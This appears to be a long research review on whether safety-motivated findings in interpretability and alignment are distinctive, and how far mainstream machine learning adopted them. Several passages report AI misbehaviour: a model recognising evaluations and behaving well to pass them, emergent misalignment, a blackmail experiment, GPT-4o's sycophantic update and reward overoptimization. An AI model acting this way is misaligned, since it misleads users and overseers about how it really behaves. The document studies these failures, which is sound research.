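Developers who fine-tune a model on code normally check whether it writes the code they want. Betley's group found emergent misalignment by asking such a model about its own alignment, which has no bearing on its coding performance. Subliminal learning is just as easy to miss, since a student model's preference for owls does not change its benchmark scores. These two findings are the best support for the idea that safety aims lead researchers to notice failures that benchmark scores do not show.

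Overoptimization is a weaker example. Customers notice when answers get worse, so any company that trains models on human preferences has a commercial reason to measure how much it can train them before that happens.

Safety researchers also study behaviour that only future models might show, as Berglund and colleagues did in their 2023 tests of out-of-context reasoning. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem that later disrupted a real evaluation. In Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in order to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction for this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that real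 examples of once hypothetical safety problems are starting to appear.

In this case, a safety aim led people to ask a question roughly two years before it had practical consequences. The reversal curse came out of the same project, but it should not be credited to the safety aim because it concerns ordinary facts in ordinary models.

A third argument is that safety aims give people a reason to study a network that already works. Nanda and colleagues' network could add every pair of numbers correctly, and someone interested only in accuracy would have stopped there. But curiosity gives people the same reason, and did so long before AI safety was a field. Barez and colleagues mention Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 traced how a small network's hidden state changed as it read a sentence. They also mention researchers who extracted simple step-by-step machines from recurrent networks in the 1990s,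 and see that research as a forerunner of today's work on circuits.

### Comparable results without a safety aim

Four well-known findings from the 2010s and 2020 came from people who did not give AI safety as their reason:

- **Adversarial examples.** In 2013, Christian Szegedy and others found that changes to an image too small for a person to notice can make a classifier give the wrong answer. They were studying what networks learn.
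- **Lottery tickets.** In 2018, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin found that a network often contains a much smaller one that learns just as well by itself, provided that it keeps its original starting weights. They hoped to make training cheaper.
- **Double descent.** Also in 2018, Mikhail Belkin and others showed that as a model grows, its error on new data can fall, rise near the size at which it can just fit the training data, and then fall again.
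- **Neural collapse.** In 2020, Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho found that if a classifier continues training after it has fitted its data, its final activations for each class shrink towards a single point, and these points become evenly spaced.

Benchmark scores had not revealed the problem of adversarial examples, because the classifiers did very well on ordinary images. Lottery tickets and neural collapse concern the internal structure of networks that already perform well. Neural collapse even overlaps with superposition. With C classes, the cosine between any two centred class means approaches −1/(C − 1), so three classes form a triangle and four form a tetrahedron. Two years later, Elhage and colleagues found the same two shapes among the features of their toy models.

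None of these four findings resembles emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task changes a model's apparent character. However, by 2025 chatbots with much of a character had been widely available for only a few years, so people outside safety research had little time to discover this effect.

Some of the safety findings were also accidents. Anyone who trained a model on facts in one direction could have noticed the reversal curse. Emergent misalignment was found by accident too, but the researchers would probably not have asked a model about its alignment if they had not worked on safety.

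This comparison also has a selection problem, because it starts from seven successes. To tell whether safety aims are especially productive, we would also need to know how many projects were attempted. If 300 safety projects produced seven major findings and 100 other projects produced four, the success rates would be 2.3% and 4%, so the other projects would have the better record despite producing fewer findings. Nobody has counts like these, and projects that lead nowhere often go unpublished. The search for a model's beliefs is one exception.

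### The search for a model's beliefs

People may one day be unable to check a very capable model's answers, and the model may give the answers its trainers like to hear. It would then be useful to read what the model represents as true directly from its activations. In 2022, Collin Burns, Jacob Steinhardt and others proposed contrast-consistent search, a way to do this without labelled answers.

The method writes each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and records the model's activations for both versions. It then subtracts the average activation of each version, so that the words "Yes" and "No" do not give the answer away. Finally, it trains a small probe to turn each activation into a probability that the statement is true. The probe minimises

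loss = (p(yes) − (1 − p(no)))² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to every statement. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 give a loss of 0.0025, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly. It also remained accurate when the prompt encouraged the model to answer incorrectly. The method therefore seemed to offer a way to separate a model's knowledge from its written answers.

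In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and others at Google DeepMind showed that a probe can minimize the loss without tracking beliefs. It can instead track any property that a question either has or lacks, such as ending with the word "banana". If the probe gives 1 and 0 to the two possible answers when a question has the property, and 0 and 1 when it doesn't, it is perfectly consistent and confident, so its loss is zero. This proof allows any kind of probe, so they ran experiments to test whether a simple one would learn the wrong property. When they added "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of film reviews, the probe tended to sort the reviews by the added word instead of by whether they were positive. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probe often tracked her opinion.

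The question was worth asking, but the first answer to it did not hold up. The method finds a prominent feature of the activations, which sometimes happens to be the truth. Safety researchers corrected the mistake themselves, including Vikrant Varma and Rohin Shah, who had also worked on the efficiency theory of grokking. This is evidence against the idea that a safety aim makes people more likely to be right, but it suggests that safety researchers are willing to check each other's work.

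### Two communities studying the same models

A longer-established group of researchers already knew that probes can mislead. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes how two communities came to study language models separately.

The first group grew out of natural language processing. From about 2016, its members looked for grammar and meaning inside neural networks, using many of the methods that safety researchers use now. They held their first dedicated workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018, and by 2020 the main natural language processing conference had a track for their work.

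The second community began in computer vision. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" around 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classifier's answer. The approach was new in vision, but when Olah's group turned to language models in 2021, others in that field were already pursuing similar goals. Many newcomers joined because they thought language models might threaten humanity's survival and that understanding them would help.

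Until mid-2023 the newcomers published mostly on blogs and forums, and some of them argued against publishing at all because it might speed up AI progress. Few people in either community read the other's work, so people lost track of where some ideas came from. For example, Nanda credited a 2022 paper in a popular guide with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes. Two other groups had applied the technique to neural networks in 2020.

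The separation also hurt the science. By 2019, language researchers had found that many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones, and had designed controls to catch this. Interpretability researchers later ran into a similar problem when evaluating sparse autoencoders.

Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the older community, and some of their paper reads as a complaint about missing citations. But they credit the work on induction heads as a real advance. Earlier studies had described what single attention heads do, and this work explained how two heads combine. They write that the newcomers' methods in language research mostly continued existing work, but that the newcomers brought energy, money and a different culture.

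### What the label "safety" may stand for

If safety researchers do find things that others miss, the reason may be the particular people rather than their aim. Olah and Amodei worked on both superposition and induction heads, and Nanda on both induction heads and grokking. Evans worked on the reversal curse, emergent misalignment and subliminal learning, and Hilton on subliminal learning and overoptimization. Shared authors link the seven findings into two clusters, so they are much weaker evidence than seven independent discoveries would be. Olah was also writing in 2015 about how to understand what networks learn, before the agenda in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" existed.

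Funding is another possible explanation. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good, have given millions of dollars to mechanistic interpretability. A training programme called MATS has brought many people into the field from outside machine learning. The same grants might have produced similar results if they had funded research driven only by curiosity, but the donors gave the money because they were worried about AI.

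Access to large models explains only some of these findings. Few groups in 2022 could have run the experiments on induction heads or overoptimization. But the network used to study grokking was tiny, and OpenAI's paying customers could fine-tune the GPT models used to study the reversal curse and emergent misalignment.

It probably also helped that researchers who posted on forums did not have to compete on benchmarks, so they could study a network that only adds numbers. But their posts did not go through reviewers who would have known the earlier literature.

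Safety researchers also have incentives that can favour striking results. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team as saying that the point of a blackmail experiment was "to have something to describe to policymakers". A good demonstration can still be good science, but a vivid example, such as GPT-4o's answers after training on insecure code, may not be typical.

### Basic science as safety work

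Some researchers would reject the distinction between safety questions and general ones. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that alignment requires a theory of how training data shapes a network's internal structure and how that structure determines its behaviour on new data. They draw on singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many weight settings fit the data equally well.

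The theory describes an idealised learner that assigns a probability to every setting of the weights. After n examples, it favours the region with the lowest value of

n · loss + λ · log n

where λ measures the complexity of the solution in that region. A solution is simple in this sense if the weights can vary a lot without making it much worse. If the loss for a single weight w is w², keeping it below 0.0001 requires w to stay within 0.01 of zero, and λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, w can be anywhere within 0.1, and λ is 1/4.

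Suppose that a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and λ = 10, while a complex one has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 50. The learner favours the simple solution until it has seen about 43,000 examples, even though the complex one fits better. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about cases where the complex solution is the behaviour developers want and the simple one is a dangerous approximation. Training on data that perfectly describe the right behaviour might then still produce the wrong model. Unlike this learner, real networks learn by gradient descent, so the theory is only a guide to what they do.

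In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025), a member of the same group, defends this kind of work with an analogy to steam boilers. In 1817 a steamboat's boiler exploded at Norwich and killed ten people. A parliamentary committee recommended practical measures such as safety valves and pressure tests, and a theory of heat followed decades later. Hoogland compares the valves to guardrails on today's models and the pressure tests to evaluations, and argues that AI needs an equivalent of thermodynamics.

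The analogy also supports the opposite view, that good questions come from people without safety aims. Sadi Carnot, whose 1824 book helped to found thermodynamics, wanted to know how much work an engine could get out of heat, not how to stop boilers from exploding. Hoogland likewise introduces singular learning theory as an answer to why very large networks do not overfit, a puzzle that also interests researchers with no safety aim. If safety needs a general theory of learning, people who don't care about safety may well supply much of it.

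### The turn to near-term uses

The largest interpretability teams have moved towards immediate problems. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a proxy task, a measurable problem on today's models that stands for a larger safety goal. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and concluded that it would have learned faster by testing them on such tasks. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a survey of the field, estimated that 30 to 60 full-time researchers were doing pragmatic interpretability.

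The team still allows for curiosity, but suggests a check after about two weeks and asks researchers to show that their insights help with some proxy task. It also holds projects on toy models and tiny language models to a higher standard, because their results may not carry over to advanced systems. At least two of the seven findings, superposition and the mechanism of grokking, would have had to meet that standard, though the team names superposition as a topic that has stayed relevant across architectures. Nanda, who led the work on grokking, now leads the DeepMind team.

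One objection is that the most important discoveries come from exploration that nobody could have justified in advance. The team replies that this "might be true" and that part of the field should work this way, but says too many researchers already do because they enjoy it. One commenter on the post objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another replied that open-ended curiosity also drove AI progress and created the present danger.

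Anthropic's team has made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team now concentrates on research likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people can learn less by reading it. Another is that investigators need to find out why models misbehaved in real incidents. Progress on the old goal has also been slow. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Hilton estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings.

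Basic science remains on Anthropic's list, and some people who made the earlier discoveries want more of it. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) argues that researchers may still lack the right concepts for describing language models, and that this holds back alignment science. Betley proposes a vocabulary for describing how training strengthens or weakens particular computations, which would be just as useful to someone studying learning for its own sake.

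## How far mainstream machine learning adopted the findings

Researchers can cite a finding without using it, so citations alone are weak evidence of influence. The evidence is stronger when people outside AI safety turn a finding into a test, base theory on it, or build models differently because of it. Evidence is plentiful for citations and tests, more limited for theory, and weakest for changes to how companies train their models.

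### Citations and conference papers

Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, studied whether research on how language models work had influenced the rest of natural language processing. They built a graph of 185,384 papers, made up of everything published at two leading conferences between 2018 and 2023, the papers those cite, and the papers that cite them. They also surveyed 138 people in the field, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability or analysis.

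Interpretability papers got most of their citations from outside their own area. A randomly chosen interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a randomly chosen machine translation paper from that year. In the survey, 60% of the respondents who worked on other topics got research ideas from interpretability, and only 9 of the 138 said it did not affect their work.

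Interpretability research had less influence on the most prominent work. A citation database rated 28 of the 50 most-cited papers on other topics as not highly influenced by any interpretability paper. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that such work acknowledges interpretability findings but probably isn't driven by them. Most survey respondents thought progress between 2019 and 2024 would have been slower without interpretability, but not impossible. Those who knew the research best rated its effect lower, and 31% of all respondents considered interpretability unimportant for engineering large language models. It had more practical influence on less prominent work. Among papers on other topics that drew heavily on one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers, over a third proposed a new method.

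Only part of this is due to AI safety research. The study counts any paper that tries to understand language systems more deeply, and most of that research had no safety aim. Its graph starts from papers published by 2023, before anyone had reported emergent misalignment or subliminal learning. It also leaves out the blogs and forums where safety researchers published much of their work. One safety contribution that stands out is the term "residual stream", which Mosbach and colleagues credit to Elhage and colleagues and describe as one of the new metaphors that help people understand models.

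*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) sorted 80,814 papers from five large AI conferences by topic. It counted 13 papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. From 2024 to 2025, the number of papers grew 3.7-fold, but their share of all papers grew about 2.7-fold because the conferences also grew. The 100 papers were only about 0.5% of the 2025 total. The count relies on keywords, so it misses papers on superposition or grokking that don't use the term "mechanistic interpretability".

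Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that the topic could reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027, because its growth resembles that of earlier topics shortly before they surged. The forecast is uncertain, since only 27% of the topics that showed this growth pattern in their test on older data went on to triple.

### From induction heads to new architectures

Induction heads are the clearest example of a safety-motivated finding that other researchers used to build something. A transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the computation it needs rises steeply as texts get longer. State space models avoid this by carrying a fixed-size memory from one token to the next, but they used to be noticeably worse at language.

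In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) tried to find out what state space models lacked. They cited the argument by Olsson and colleagues that induction heads account for most in-context learning, and tested the models on two small tasks. In the induction task, a special token appears once within a sequence and again at the end, and the model has to recall what followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3", then sees one of the letters again and has to give its number.

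"Hungry Hungry Hippos: Towards Language Modeling with State Space Models" introduced a layer called H3 that can recall earlier tokens and compare tokens across a sequence. For example, given "a 2 b 3 a", it can recall that "2" followed the first "a". Part of the layer stores the last few tokens, so when it reaches "2" it still has a record of the "a" before it. One multiplication lets "2" into long-term memory only if "a" came just before, and another releases "2" when "a" returns. This closely resembles the induction circuit, in which one attention head records the preceding token and a later head finds a match, but H3 doesn't compare every pair of tokens.

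| Model | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.6 |

The task scores come from two-layer models, and the perplexities, where lower is better, come from 12-layer models. H3 solved the tasks, and its perplexity on real text was almost as low as the transformer's. A hybrid that kept two attention layers did better than the transformer, with a perplexity of 19.6. But the tasks are only a rough guide to perplexity, since Gated State Spaces did worse than S4D on both tasks yet had a lower perplexity.

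A year later, Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, used the induction task and a copying task to motivate a further change. In simplified form, earlier state space models updated their memory h with the same rule at every token:

hₜ = a · hₜ₋₁ + b · xₜ

If a and b are both 1, the memory is a sum of every token so far, including the irrelevant ones. If a is 0.9, only about 0.003% of a token's contribution is left after 100 more tokens. Mamba calculates a and b from the current token, so at an irrelevant token it can set a close to 1 and b close to 0, which leaves the memory almost unchanged, however long the text is.

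Gu and Dao trained a small Mamba model on induction sequences of 256 tokens. It made no mistakes on sequences of about a million tokens, roughly 4,000 times as long, while no other design they tested worked beyond twice the training length. The comparison with attention is incomplete because memory limits prevented them from testing attention models beyond 16,384 tokens. The task was also very simple, with a vocabulary of 16 tokens. On ordinary text, though, a Mamba model with 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size.

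Commercial developers have since used related designs. *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) reports that recurrent networks, the family that includes Mamba, have returned to industrial language models, and cites the Qwen team as an example. *MDN* (2026) describes Kimi Delta Attention, a layer from the team behind the Kimi models, as optimized for associative recall. Induction heads have therefore probably had some influence on full-sized models, but only through several intermediate steps and alongside many other ideas.

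### Where the recall test came from

The associative recall task is older than the work of Olsson and colleagues, whom Okpekpe and Orvieto credit with introducing it. Alex Graves and others used a task with the same name in 2014 to test neural Turing machines, and Fu and colleagues cite a separate source for it. In the later paper *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) trace associative recall itself to John Hopfield's work of 1982. Safety research contributed the induction task and, more importantly, a reason to believe that such tasks matter for language models.

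The older task is also closer to what induction heads do. An induction head can match any token, whereas the induction task in the H3 experiments always used the same special token as the cue. *Flash STU* (Liu, Dogariu and colleagues, 2024) simplified this task further by filling the rest of the sequence with blanks. A model can pass that version by learning to detect one particular symbol.

### Recall tests in 2025 and 2026

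In 2023 Simran Arora and others introduced a harder version called multi-query associative recall, with a vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens and several questions per sequence. *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models* (2026) describes it as widely used, though it proposes more demanding tests of which information a model retains. Papers introducing new architectures now often report scores on the task. In one setting in *Bilateral Log-Linear Attention* (2026), for example, the new design averaged 90% accuracy, compared with 49% for Mamba-2 and 99% for a transformer. *Parallax* (2026) uses a benchmark in which four of the six tasks test recall.

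These scores can mislead if researchers don't tune each model carefully. In more than 3,000 training runs, Okpekpe and Orvieto found that transformers learned multi-query recall at a wide range of learning rates. Mamba and another recurrent design, Hyena, scored near zero at most rates and almost perfectly within a narrow window. Earlier comparisons used only a few widely spaced rates, so they could miss that window. With finer tuning, Mamba solved the task on sequences that had seemed too long for it.

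A good score also doesn't mean a model contains induction heads. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that well-tuned recurrent models could learn the task with a single layer, while a one-layer transformer did no better than guessing. The recurrent models showed no clear sign of forming induction heads during training. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) reports the same difference in the number of layers needed for a version of the task where the right answer depends on context.

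Lindqvist and Orvieto raise a more basic problem: a model that can learn recall may still not learn it from ordinary text. They studied linear attention, another design with fixed-size memory. A single layer trained only on recall retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 pairs. But ordinary language training did not reliably teach a linear attention model to copy from its context.

They suspect that ordinary text gives the models too little practice. Only 1.7% of the tokens in their sample completed a rare pair that had already appeared in the same text. On those tokens, the linear attention models had a loss 0.12 to 0.22 nats higher than the transformer's. Averaged over all tokens, that adds only about 0.002 to 0.004 nats to the loss. Two models can therefore have almost the same overall loss and still differ considerably in recall, which makes it hard to accept *MDN*'s claim that the recall test is "highly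 predictive of language modeling performance".

The difference between models also depends on how the prompt is worded. When the text accompanying questions from the TriviaQA dataset contained an altered answer, the transformer gave that answer 16.4% of the time and the best linear attention model 14.4%. When the prompt ended with the four words that came just before the answer in the text, the figures rose to 73.8% and 60.3%.

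Lindqvist and Orvieto then changed the training instead of the architecture. During the last fifth of training, they repeated sentences within the text and gave more weight to predictions that benefit from distant context. Together, these changes closed the gap in recall over long distances but made general language modelling slightly worse.

### Theory and textbooks

Theorists outside AI safety have taken up at least three of the findings. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a book on deep learning theory from Sun Yat-sen University, has separate chapters on superposition and sparse autoencoders, grokking, and training from human preferences. The grokking chapter covers modular addition and the hidden progress before the jump in accuracy. Most of the book's 23 chapters are about older topics, such as which functions a network can represent and why it generalises.

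These findings have also led to new mathematics, including Liu, Liu and Gore's account of scaling and Xu and colleagues' proof about ridge regression. Aouad and colleagues, who proved limits on what preference data can achieve, call the overoptimization paper by Gao and colleagues "seminal". They also point out that the square-root growth of the gold reward has a precedent in a 2016 analysis by Russo and Zou, which came from outside AI safety and studied the bias that arises when people choose what to report after looking at their data.

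A broader survey of the field gives these findings less prominence. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), 14 researchers, mostly from universities, argue that a mathematical theory of training is taking shape. They compare it to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect the two to help each other. Their summary table of progress includes examples such as scaling laws for language models and the difference between lazy and feature learning, but none of the seven findings. The communities also overlap, since one of the 14, Eric Michaud, co-wrote *Omnigrok*.

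A finding that theorists accept doesn't necessarily affect engineering. Simon and colleagues write that developers still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that they use little theory in their daily work.

### Divergence limits and reward model checks

Of the seven findings, the overoptimization laws seem the most likely to have changed everyday training. Aouad and colleagues describe a "consensus recipe" in which developers keep a model within a preset KL divergence of its starting point. But the main techniques for doing this are older than the laws. OpenAI researchers were already using a KL penalty to fine-tune language models in 2019.

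Anthropic researchers used a common check on reward models in work published in April 2022, six months before the paper by Gao and colleagues. They split their preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then optimized the language model against one reward model and scored it with both. If only the first reward model's score keeps rising, the language model is exploiting errors specific to that reward model. The check can't reveal errors that both reward models share.

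The laws have influenced teaching. In *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a lecture from a course on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), Lambert calls the paper by Gao and colleagues seminal and explains its curves in detail. He describes the KL penalty as the main tool against overoptimization in practice, although Gao and colleagues found that it gave no higher gold reward than stopping an unpenalised run early.

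Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), goes further and states that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL divergence, which conflicts with that tentative result. The field seems to have adopted the curves more readily than the evidence about the penalty. Separately, the textbook says KL divergence is worth tracking because a very large value can indicate a bug or a broken model.

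A developer cannot simply copy a safe limit from a published curve. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained three sizes of Pythia model with a method that has no KL penalty. The 1-billion- and 6.9-billion-parameter models drifted steadily without an immediate collapse, while the 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized severely at a similar divergence. Such curves are more useful for comparing methods in research. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) uses a gold reward model and the curve fitted by Gao and colleagues to evaluate a new preference-training method.

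Knowing about overoptimization has not prevented it in commercial products. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o agree with almost anything users said, and withdrew it three days later. According to Lambert, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which came to dominate the other rewards. The new version did well on benchmarks, and users preferred it in trials. Expert testers thought it "felt off", but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have stopped the release.

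Gao and Schulman were working at OpenAI when they measured the same kind of failure in 2022. Their scaling laws would not have been enough to catch this one, because they require a gold reward to compare with the proxy. The obvious candidate for the gold reward here was user preference in trials, and users preferred the flawed version.

Lambert also describes a more careful choice by the developers of Olmo 3, an open model. They released a version with better mathematics, coding and reasoning scores instead of the versions that did best on chat benchmarks judged by a language model. This follows the same logic as checking a proxy against an independent measure, but in the lecture Lambert does not attribute the decision to the overoptimization laws.

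The reversal curse became well known, but its discovery changed very little. Ordinary left-to-right models still showed it in the 2026 experiments by Jeon and colleagues, despite several proposed fixes.

### Whether the findings speed up AI

Within months of the paper on induction heads, Fu and colleagues had used its explanation of in-context learning to design H3, a more efficient kind of language model. Their hybrid version generated text 2.4 times as fast as a transformer. Interpretability researchers who once argued against publishing their work were worried about this kind of use. But half of the people surveyed by Mosbach and colleagues named better performance as a reason interpretability research matters.

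The size of the effect depends on what would have happened without the work on induction heads. Associative recall tests already existed, and people working on state space models had a strong reason to find out why transformers were better at language. If they would have designed something like H3 a year later anyway, the work on induction heads brought that design forward by a year. It would have sped up AI as a whole by much less, because most developers kept using and improving transformers. The survey's conclusion that progress would have been slower but not impossible without interpretability also suggests a modest effect.

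The risk also varies between findings. Emergent misalignment and subliminal learning are failures that developers want to avoid, and knowing about them does little to help make models more capable. The risk is less clear for superposition, which Liu, Liu and Gore propose encouraging, because this could make models harder to interpret as well as more capable.

Research on overoptimization has the most direct commercial use. Lambert reports that preference training improved the open Tülu 3 models at math and coding as well as conversation. Knowing how far to take such training before quality falls can help developers both avoid harmful models and build more capable ones.
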